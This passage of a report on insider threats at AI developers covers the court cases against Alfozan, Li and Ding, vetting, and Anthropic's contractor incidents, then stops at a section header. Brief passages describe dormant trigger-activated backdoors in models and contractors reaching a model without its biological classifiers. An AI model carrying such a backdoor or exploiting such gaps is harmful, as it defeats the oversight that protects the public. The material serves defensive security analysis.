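Physical access control failed at least once, if the man in the October 5 footage is Alfozan. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but that rule did not physically prevent entry, and the public accounts do not explain how he got in. Forlini treats the October 5 entry as a continuing breakdown in security, but OpenAI may have left him some access to help the investigation. OpenAI says it coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The recorder was already gone, and the new camera was running. Shutting him out completely on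 September 30 would have protected the office better, but it would also have warned him, and investigators would not have the footage of someone checking behind the television. Whether OpenAI deliberately allowed the October 5 entry is unknown, as are the restrictions already in force that day.

The largest gap is the lack of public proof that the device recorded any speech. When OpenAI copied the memory card, nobody could recover or decrypt any file on it. OpenAI and the Justice Department have called the contents encrypted, while the affidavit says only that they may have been. The case could still succeed, because the charge covers "endeavoring" to use a device to intercept speech as well as using one.

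### The Saudi question

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) quotes the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI on foreign threats and counterintelligence. The suspicion of foreign involvement has a precedent in the same federal district, where prosecutors once charged two former Twitter employees over passing users' information to Saudi officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*.

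The evidence offered for a Saudi connection came up in arguments over whether Alfozan might flee. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, prosecutors said he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate had offered to help with his bail. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held pending trial.

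The defense has offered an innocent explanation for some of this. Prosecutors noted that a Saudi military official rebooked a flight for Alfozan's wife and baby after Alfozan's arrest. His lawyer said the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by 凤凰网, a Chinese news site. A job offer from a wealthy government is also fairly ordinary for an AI engineer in 2026, and no published evidence shows that the royal asked for a recording.

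Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6. On November 24, Tse reversed course and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

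*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial is set for January 20, 2027. The judge is Chhabria, who threw out the espionage counts against Ding. A foreign government was suspected early in both cases, but no court has so far found proof that one was involved. An insider-risk program that sorts its cases by presumed sponsor would have little evidence to use when it has to act. Each company could establish what its employee had accessed much sooner than it could identify a sponsor.

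### Charges over AI hardware

Other recent cases involve suppliers of the equipment AI companies depend on, rather than model developers. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in an investigation into chip smuggling, and Super Micro's co-founder faces US charges over exports of servers to China, The Next Web reports. The alleged conduct involves moving goods, which doesn't require confidential files, so data loss prevention would do little to stop an insider who helps send chips to a prohibited buyer. A company would have to check orders, shipping records and the identity of the final customer, which sales and export-compliance staff usually handle.

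## Departing employees, lawsuits between AI companies, and what detection missed

Ding downloaded Google's files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, allegedly copied files three days before giving notice. xAI sued Li and then OpenAI, which had offered him a job. The court papers give exact dates for the alleged copying, the resignation and the discovery, so a security team can work out which checks would have caught Li in time.

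### Why the weeks around a resignation are risky

An employee who is about to leave still has all the access her job required, and she may have a use for the files elsewhere. The threat of dismissal no longer deters her much. She also has a deadline, because her access ends on her last day. Some departing employees take confidential material without meaning any harm, when they copy old code samples along with their payslips and family photographs.

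A company is often the last to know that an employee is leaving, because she may interview with a rival for weeks and she decides when to tell her employer. The risky period therefore starts before she resigns, and any check triggered by her resignation letter has to review her earlier activity.

Motive and opportunity are sound reasons to expect the risk to rise in these weeks. Court cases can't be used to estimate how much it rises, because companies search the logs of people who leave more closely than the logs of people who stay.

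### What a company can check before the last day

Without anyone's permission, a company can search its own logs for bulk downloads, newly compressed archives and uploads to outside addresses. How far back it searches matters. On the day Li resigned, a search of the previous week would have covered the alleged copying. Ding's periodic uploads stopped about seven months before he resigned, so even a 90-day search would have missed them. A search of the past year would have covered the later uploads, but the analyst would also have had far more innocent activity to sort through.

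The company can also take back its laptop and copy the disk before IT staff wipe it for a new hire. At a company that hires dozens of people a week, they may wipe it within days.

Logs may show that a file went to somebody's personal cloud storage, but the company cannot open that account without the owner's consent or a court order. xAI tried to get consent in advance through its employment agreement, which required departing staff to hand over a copy of any confidential information on their personal systems, then delete it from those systems, and let the company inspect them on reasonable request.

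An exit interview is most useful after the log search. The interviewer can ask where the employee is going, what she will work on, and which personal devices and accounts she has used for work. If she denies using private storage and the logs show an upload, the company discovers the discrepancy before she leaves. If she made an honest mistake, she can easily correct it.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

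Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok, the company's AI model, and had broad access to the company's technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled on July 25, 2025, the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs.

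He resigned on July 28. On August 1, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for and returned all company documents. OpenAI expected him to start on August 19.

xAI discovered the upload on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent data theft. That was 17 days after the alleged copying and ten days after Li had left, but eight days before he was due at OpenAI. If a company reviews such logs every 30 days, and an employee copies files on a random day in between, it has a 23% chance of finding out within the seven days that Li still had at xAI. Its chance of finding out within the 25 days before his planned start at OpenAI is 83%. A search prompted by the resignation itself would not depend on luck.

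xAI had a contractual right to inspect Li's systems before he left and didn't use it. The company explains that it trusted him as one of its earliest employees, relied on the certificate, and let him go without further investigation. The certificate did help later, because xAI could sue him for fraud and for breaking a second contract. But it did nothing to stop the files from leaving.

xAI emailed Li a demand letter on the day of the discovery. He allegedly changed the password of the most important account that same day. At meetings on August 14 and 15, with his criminal defense lawyer present, he admitted taking files and covering his tracks, xAI says, and gave the company a handwritten statement. On August 18 he agreed to let a forensic expert copy his devices and accounts. The credentials he supplied did not include the new password, which his lawyer said he could not remember, and xAI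 says it then found other accounts that he had not mentioned.

OpenAI did the opposite with Alfozan in 2026, holding back while the FBI gathered evidence. xAI had reason to hurry because Li was about to join a competitor, but it alerted him by sending the letter before anyone had secured the account.

On September 2, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which required Li to surrender for up to 14 days the devices and online storage he had created or used since joining xAI. It also barred him from any generative-AI work at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted.

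Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had conceded that the judge would issue an order, but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. Agents took three phones and several computers. On September 9, Lin ruled that Li had to testify but could invoke his right to silence question by question. She scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for December 2, 2025. Li's filings describe him as the subject of a criminal investigation, which does not mean he was charged, and the restraining order did not decide whether he was liable.

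### xAI's suit against OpenAI

On September 24, 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" to obtain xAI's secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Apart from Li, the main figure was Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who allegedly copied source code to a personal device with AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless file transfer. xAI also accused a senior finance executive of taking its data-center expansion plan to OpenAI.

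xAI tried to connect OpenAI to the copying through a recruiter. She had messaged several of the engineers on Signal, an encrypted app, and had allegedly sent Li a link to a cloud storage location the day before he uploaded xAI's code. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the company replied that the link led to ordinary paperwork about pay and benefits. xAI's own complaint had Li uploading the code to his personal account, OpenAI noted, and never alleged that he passed it on. Li had never worked at OpenAI, which revoked its offer.

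OpenAI again relied on xAI's account of what Fraiture did. xAI had alleged that he deleted the code while on garden leave, a notice period in which an employee stays on the payroll but stops working. If so, he no longer had the files when he started at OpenAI. A company can use garden leave to review a departing employee's logs before they join a rival.

Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI asked for six months to investigate further, but she refused, reasoning that the company should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

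xAI filed a new version in March. It now argued that OpenAI had used its interviews with Li to draw out secrets, but Lin considered questions about past projects a routine part of hiring. If such questions were enough, she reasoned, any employer who asked about a candidate's earlier work could face a lawsuit, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported. On June 15, 2026, she dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning that xAI cannot refile it. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) gives her reasons: xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

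### When a new employer is liable

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company that acquires a trade secret misappropriates it only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. A former employer has roughly three ways to hold the new employer liable. It can show that the new employer itself received or used the secret, that the new employer induced the theft, or that an employee used the secret in the course of her new job, which can make the new employer responsible for her conduct.

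xAI had evidence about its own side of the wall and almost none about OpenAI's. A group of engineers left at about the same time, spoke to the same recruiter, and in two cases allegedly downloaded files while negotiating job offers. Lin found that these facts together did not support an inference that OpenAI had encouraged theft. Beck Reed Riden suggests what might have been enough: a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material, a job offer that depended on it, or signs of xAI's work in OpenAI's products.

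Stopping an employee early can also weaken the case against the rival. The restraining order kept Li out of generative-AI work at OpenAI, and because he never started there, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used what he took. That was a good outcome for security, but it may be part of why xAI lost its lawsuit against OpenAI.

A company that files a weak suit also risks having to pay the defendant's legal fees. The federal statute lets a court order this if the company brought the claim in bad faith. OpenAI raised this in its defense, though such awards are rare.

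### Why California law puts more weight on detection

California has a strong public policy against non-compete agreements, which stop a departing employee from working for a rival for some time. Because of that policy, its courts also reject "inevitable disclosure," the theory that someone in a very similar new job is bound to use her old employer's secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court reasoned that the theory would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. Another California court held in 2010 that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation.

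In a state that accepts inevitable disclosure, a company may be able to delay an engineer's move without knowing whether she took anything. In California, it needs evidence of an act, and its own logs are usually the first place to find it. xAI used its logs and Li's reported admissions to obtain an order that worked much like a temporary non-compete. Without that evidence, it could have shown only that an engineer had left for a competitor, which is legal.

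The order came 22 days after the discovery and two weeks after Li's planned start date. If OpenAI had let him start on schedule, he could have worked there for two weeks before the order. So a California company needs to detect copying early enough to get a court order before the employee starts the new job.

The difference between states in non-compete law is easy to overstate, because a non-compete does not recover files an employee has taken. It would also have been little use against Ding, who founded a company in China while he still worked at Google.

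### USB drives, a rival's car and a sabotaged model

In December 2025 Musk's social media company, X, sued Yao Yue, its former head of infrastructure optimization. X accuses her of downloading 6 million lines of its source code to USB drives and using its trade secrets to build her own company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025). X had fired her after she criticized Musk in social media posts. Copying to a USB drive is a familiar way to take data, and an egress limit doesn't stop it because nothing is sent over the network. The company would have to block or record the use of removable drives on each laptop.

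Unlike with a resignation, the company chooses when a dismissal happens and can end the employee's access before telling them. This doesn't protect the company if the employee expected to be dismissed, as someone who publicly criticizes the owner well might.

Evidence can also come from outside the company. WeRide, a self-driving car developer, accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one employee's last day, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving. WeRide's expert told the court that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, a position WeRide used but most competitors did not. A federal court in California found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction in 2019.

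That method would be hard to use against a maker of language models. New abilities appear across the industry every few months, so a sudden improvement at a rival proves little. Even a model's developers cannot trace most of what it does to particular code or data. Beck Reed Riden concludes that without access to the rival's internal records, it may be impossible to tell whether a stolen file contributed to a finished model.

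The intern accused of sabotaging model training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, would not have needed to take anything out of the company. Crude sabotage tends to get noticed because training runs fail, though engineers may spend weeks looking for an ordinary bug first. A hidden backdoor is worse. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final TrojAI report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes backdoors that stay dormant in normal testing and activate only when a specific trigger appears.

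The TrojAI teams developed ways to find backdoors in finished models, but the traditional methods are infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also unsolved. Models can develop similar weaknesses by accident during training, so a saboteur could claim that a backdoor was unintentional. An investigator who finds a flaw would still have to show that a person put it there, probably from the history of changes to code and data.

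### The cases compared

The table covers the cases about information or model training in this section and the previous one. A dash marks a missing date or cause. Only Ding's case has ended in a criminal conviction, and most of the other entries are based on one side's account.

| Case | Route | First known harmful act | Discovery | Time to detection | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
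| Ding, Google | Notes converted to PDFs, then uploaded to a personal cloud account | May 21, 2022 | — | Probably 18 months or more | — |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (pleaded not guilty) | Audio recorder hidden in a meeting room | About September 28, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | About 2 days | Physical sweep of the room |
| Li, xAI | Upload from work laptop to personal storage | July 25, 2025 | August 11, 2025 | 17 days | Routine review of security logs |
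| Fraiture, xAI | AirDrop to a personal device | — | — | — | — |
| Yue, X | USB drives | — | — | — | — |
| WeRide's former executives | Copied source code | — | — | — | — |
| Intern, ByteDance | Interference with training, with no data leaving | — | — | — | — |

Only two of the seven intervals are known with any precision, and they come from very different kinds of detection. An average would be meaningless. The cases are more useful for the weaknesses they have in common:

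- Records existed long before anyone acted on them. xAI's software had logged Li's upload 17 days before the discovery, and Google had records of Ding's. Both companies could have found the copying sooner by reading what they already had.
- Simple disguises were enough to get files out. Ding changed the format, and Li allegedly renamed and compressed his files. Li's deletion of logs on his laptop failed to hide the upload, presumably because the security software kept its own record. A company should store such records where the employee cannot erase them.
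- Nobody connected facts that different departments held. xAI knew about Li's resignation on July 28, but it credits a routine review with the discovery two weeks later. His share sale would have been a poor warning by itself, since many employees sell shares when they can.
- Signed promises took the place of checks. Ding had accepted a code of conduct and Li certified that he had returned everything. A dishonest employee will sign both.
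- Companies lost sight of information once it reached a personal account or device. xAI needed Li's cooperation, and then a judge, to find out where its files were.

xAI's later complaint against OpenAI claimed that the company restricted access to Grok's code, limited outside transfers and monitored unusual downloads. It had a legal reason to describe these controls generously, because they help to satisfy the reasonable-measures test. If they worked as described, they still did not prevent one engineer from allegedly uploading the entire code base.

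### The cases nobody sees

A theft appears in the table only if somebody noticed it and a company or prosecutor made it public. Both conditions make some kinds of theft more likely to appear than others. Suppose insiders take methods by copying files as often as by memorizing them, and companies catch half of those who copy files but only 2% of those who rely on memory. About 96% of the known cases would then involve files, and a company that planned from those cases would spend nearly all its effort on file copying, even though it accounts for only half of the thefts.

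Detection times are skewed too. If a company discovers four of ten thefts after an average of 17 days and never discovers the other six, its records will show an average detection time of 17 days, even though the typical theft was never detected.

Court cases are an even smaller sample, because a company is more likely to sue when it can name a person and list the files. If the evidence is thin, it may settle quietly or do nothing. Lin's rulings will probably discourage some suits against rivals, so future court records may contain fewer such disputes even if theft becomes more common.

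Sharing incidents privately would help reveal cases that companies detect but never litigate. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked better sharing of threat information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities, behind a national strategy to deter attacks by states. Sharing would not reveal thefts that nobody has noticed. To test whether it would catch such thefts, a company can ask a trusted employee to copy harmless marked files to a personal account and time how long security staff take to notice. The result applies only to the route tested, but it includes failures to detect copying, which court records leave out.

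## Vetting employees and contractors

Vetting would probably have done little to stop the insiders in the court cases. Ding, Li and Alfozan all had real careers under their own names, and in each case the first alleged misconduct came more than a year after hiring. But vetting can keep out someone who uses a false name or hides another employer. For many contractors, it is also the only time anyone checks them individually.

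### What each check can find

US employers must examine documents showing a new hire's identity and right to work within three business days of her start date. This check catches poor forgeries but can miss a stolen identity, because the name, birth date and Social Security number belong to a real person with a clean record. To catch a stolen identity, the employer has to compare the face on the document with the person who was interviewed and the person who turns up for work. One day in the office is enough to do this, but a fully remote hire may never meet anyone who has seen her identity documents.

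The company or a screening firm confirms a candidate's degrees with universities and jobs with past employers, using contact details it has looked up itself. These checks catch invented degrees and false dates, but often not the reason the candidate left their last job. Many employers confirm only dates and titles for fear of a lawsuit, and candidates pick their own references.

Next, the candidate fills out a form declaring any outside jobs, advisory roles, investments in competitors, and close relatives who work for one. One conversation is enough to settle most of these conflicts. A dishonest candidate will leave the form blank, as Ding in effect did when he didn't tell Google about either of his Chinese companies. But a false answer at least gives the employer grounds to dismiss her later.

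Questions about foreign ties cover jobs, grants or payments from a foreign government, and membership in state-sponsored talent programs. They don't reveal ties that the candidate hides or that begin later. According to prosecutors, the Saudi royal in touch with Alfozan was recruiting him when he already worked at OpenAI.

Investigators check these declarations against public material, which is called open-source research. OpenAI once advertised for an Open Source Insider Risk Investigator to search social media, news and public records for signs of insider risk and of foreign governments' involvement in stealing intellectual property. The job included due diligence on individuals and organizations. Such searches can turn up a company registered in the candidate's name, or a conference talk she gave under another affiliation. They work badly for people with common names and for records in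 a language the investigator can't read. A careless match can also attribute a stranger's history to the applicant.

All these checks go out of date, so a company can repeat some of them during employment. A search of Chinese business registers in the summer of 2023 might have found Ding's company. That would have been too late to prevent his periodic uploads, but months before he downloaded the files to his own computer.

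Rechecking 5,000 employees every year with a two-hour search on each would take 10,000 hours, the work of about five full-time analysts. Limiting the searches to the 300 people with the most sensitive access would take 600 hours. With yearly searches, a conflict that begins at a random point in the year would still go unnoticed for six months on average.

### Legal limits on a private employer

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law, covers background reports that an employer buys from a screening firm. The employer must tell the candidate in a separate document that it will order a report, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. This protects candidates from being rejected because of errors, such as another person's criminal record appearing in their report, but it also shows a planted applicant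 what the company found.

State and city laws also restrict vetting. San Francisco's Fair Chance Ordinance, which OpenAI cited in its job advertisement, bars employers from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. California employers cannot demand an applicant's social media passwords. The state also bans most credit checks on applicants, except for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would include many research jobs. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors in hiring.

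Two federal laws limit how employers can use nationality in vetting. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. It doesn't give engineers on temporary work visas this protection, but Title VII still covers them.

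Export rules sometimes require a company to ask about nationality. If an employee in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the government treats this as an export to the colleague's country (a "deemed export"), and the company may need a license first. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign for this purpose. The rules also don't cover published research. A company can reduce the conflict with discrimination law by choosing the candidate first and then having separate compliance staff work out whether the job needs a license. If it refuses to hire people from certain countries to avoid applying for licenses, it risks breaking that law.

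### Why companies cannot use security clearances

Federal agencies grant security clearances only for work that needs classified information, so a company cannot get them for its staff merely because its secrets are valuable. Government investigators can interview an applicant's neighbors and former colleagues, consult law-enforcement and intelligence files, and keep checking after the clearance is granted. A private employer has no right to most of those records. It cannot, for example, find out whether the FBI suspects an applicant of working for a foreign intelligence service.

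Clearances also normally go only to US citizens, so a developer that copied the system would shut out many of the researchers it wants to hire. Gekker and colleagues propose that governments and companies together develop vetting suited to sensitive AI work, though their experts did not rank this among the top ten priorities. A clearance also does not guarantee that someone is trustworthy. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow.

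### North Korean workers with stolen names

North Korea's remote-worker schemes provide the best public evidence of how well ordinary identity checks work, and they have fooled many companies. A worker abroad applies for an IT job under a stolen or purchased American identity. A helper in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it running at home alongside others, an arrangement known as a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop remotely, so the employer sees logins from an American address.

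Two US nationals helped North Korean remote IT workers get jobs at more than 100 companies using at least 80 stolen identities, according to the Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The scheme brought in more than $5 million. The United Nations estimates that North Korea earns a total of $250 million to $600 million a year from remote workers, a figure cited in Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026).

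More charges followed on October 13, 2026, as part of the measures described in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026). Prosecutors charged 14 people, according to Otto's *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (2026). Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (2026) reports that agents raided more than 40 Texas homes in September and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The two Americans arrested allegedly helped the workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, including some cybersecurity companies.

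That is about $43,000 per company, a few months' pay for a typical American software engineer, so perhaps many of the jobs ended quickly. The Department of Justice says such workers have also stolen proprietary data and extorted their employers, so the danger is greater than the wages suggest. Someone who joined an AI developer only for the salary could still read its code.

The usual checks fail because the stolen identity belongs to a real person with a clean record, so the documents match government records and the criminal search finds nothing. The useful signs are in the applicant's behavior. Skadden says these workers avoid unscheduled video calls, and it cites FBI warnings that some use face-swapping software in interviews or reuse phone numbers and email addresses across several invented applicants. An employer can search its own applicant records for repeated contact details, but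 it can't see whether someone has used the same phone number to apply to a rival. Requiring new hires to collect their laptops in person, with identification, would defeat most laptop farms, but the company would also lose some good remote candidates.

An FBI official, quoted by the Department of Justice, has asked companies to improve their vetting of remote workers.

### Tighter screening since 2025

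Several people close to OpenAI told the press that the company strengthened its staff vetting in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI had been expanding its security since 2024 but sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Outsiders with access to a model can do this, so stricter staff vetting would not have prevented the alleged copying.

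The details of the enhanced vetting are not public, and other developers have published little about theirs. OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025, after the tightening had begun. Nothing public suggests that there was anything to find at the time, so the hire doesn't prove that the vetting failed.

### Should nationality count?

A company that fears espionage by a particular government may want to vet everyone from that country more closely. Critics object that this punishes people for their birthplace and will drive away researchers the company needs. They often point to the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. The department ended it after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent, although the official who closed it said he had found no bias in the prosecutions.

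Nationality is also a poor filter. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of whom come from a country with an active intelligence service. Three of the 1,000 and two of the other 4,000 secretly work for a foreign government. A person in the first group is six times as likely to be an agent, but if the company treats all 1,000 as suspects, it wrongs 997 people and still misses two of the five agents. If 5% of the group leave because they feel distrusted, the company also loses 50 employees, who will still remember what they learned there.

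Supporters of closer scrutiny reply that foreign governments themselves use nationality to decide whom to recruit. An engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government may face threats that a colleague from Ohio would not, and a company that refuses to discuss this risk can't help her if she is threatened.

That is a good reason to ask every employee about contact with foreign governments and to give them someone they can safely tell if they are pressured, but a much weaker reason to treat nationality as evidence of risk. The North Korean workers posed as Americans and had American helpers, so screening by declared nationality would have missed them. Ding's undisclosed job as a chief executive was what mattered in his case, and it would have been just as serious a conflict if his company had been in Palo Alto.

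A fairer rule bases the depth of vetting on the job, so that everyone who can copy model weights goes through the same checks. This still burdens some people more than others, because an employee with relatives and former employers abroad has more to declare. The company can soften the effect by keeping her answers from her manager and telling her in advance how it will use them.

### Contractors

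AI developers rely on many people they don't employ. Many work for data-labelling vendors, where they rate a model's answers, write better ones or try to provoke bad ones, and the developer trains models on the results. Some contractors also read users' conversations, which raises privacy problems.

Contract workers supplied by a vendor have few ties to the AI developer. The vendor hires and pays them, often for a short project. They usually own no shares in the developer, and nobody there knows them well enough to notice a change in their behavior. The developer may not even choose how the vendor screens them.

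Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, shows how large a contractor workforce can be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms over an 11-month period. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The 50,000 figure includes everyone who had access at some point, so the ratio on a given day was lower than nine to one, but contractors may still have outnumbered employees.

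### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's most capable models run with blocking classifiers, separate programs that stop conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. The company first released such models in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not check anything sent through the human feedback platforms. Contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers.

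The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached the people who review suspicious conversations. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but nobody had a reason to search them.

Vetting did not make up for the missing filters. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers its safeguards are meant for. Before April 2026, it says, someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. A red-teaming role, in which people are paid to coax harmful answers out of a model, would have given that person enough access.

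To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | — |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

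Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers. By Anthropic's account, red-teaming was the job an attacker would have wanted, and an attacker's questions would have looked like everyone else's work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, the chance that they included a single malicious one was 8%. If there were ten malicious transcripts, the chance of reading at least one was about 57%. The reader would then have had to recognize it as malicious. The review also depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

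Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also believes there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosures, recommends keeping the logs running even if blocking stops, and regularly sending known harmful test messages through the system to see whether it reacts. A monthly test on the contractor platforms would have exposed the fault within weeks, without anyone needing to know who the contractors were.

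### The misused API key

The second incident involved deliberate misuse. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which confirmed that a few people working for data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable.

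The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web, the contractors took no model weights and did not reach customer data or the company's core networks.

Anthropic responded quickly, but only after someone outside the company spoke up. Without that tip, the contractors might have kept their access for much longer. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He agrees that biological misuse is unlikely but worries far more about distillation, since the contractors could have collected the model's answers to train another model.

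Press reports that same month described a similar breach, in which members of an online forum had reportedly been using Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they gained access with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor and had no sign that the activity had spread further. The reports match the API key incident in model, month and vendor route, but it is unclear whether they describe the same event.

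### How much vetting contractors need

Basic checks on contractors are affordable. At an assumed $50 each, checking 50,000 people would cost $2.5 million, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on personnel in the first half of 2026. A developer can write a minimum vetting standard that includes a live identity check into its vendor contracts, and audit a sample of the vendors' vetting files.

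A basic check mostly confirms a person's name and looks for a criminal record, and someone who wants a model's help building a weapon, or wants to copy its answers, may have no record. Spending two hours per person on interviews and open-source research would take 100,000 hours for a workforce of 50,000 that may be gone in a few months. It makes more sense to treat most contractors as members of the public, with every filter on by default, and to reserve thorough vetting for the few whose work requires an unfiltered model.

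## Limiting what each employee can reach

Vetting at hiring cannot stop an employee who later decides to steal or sabotage, but access controls can limit how much she takes or damages. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main controls. The company published it with Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter ASL-3 standard. That standard aims to stop most attackers, including less sophisticated insiders, from stealing model weights.

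### Permissions that run out

Need-to-know access weakens when employees change teams and keep their old permissions. If permissions have expiry dates, nobody has to remember to remove them. An engineer who receives one new permission a month would hold 36 after three years if none expired. If each expired after 90 days, she would hold about three, plus any she had renewed. Expiry mainly inconveniences people who use a permission only rarely, such as an engineer who discovers during a night-time outage that her access ran out last week.

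Temporary permissions are most useful for the model weights. Suppose 50 engineers each need to work directly with the weights for four hours a month. With permanent permissions, all 50 accounts can reach the weights at any moment, and so can anyone who takes over one of those accounts. If each permission lasts only four hours, an average of about 0.3 accounts can reach the weights at a time, and security staff have far less activity to watch.

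In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had since reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but did not give the number remaining.

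### A second person for the weights

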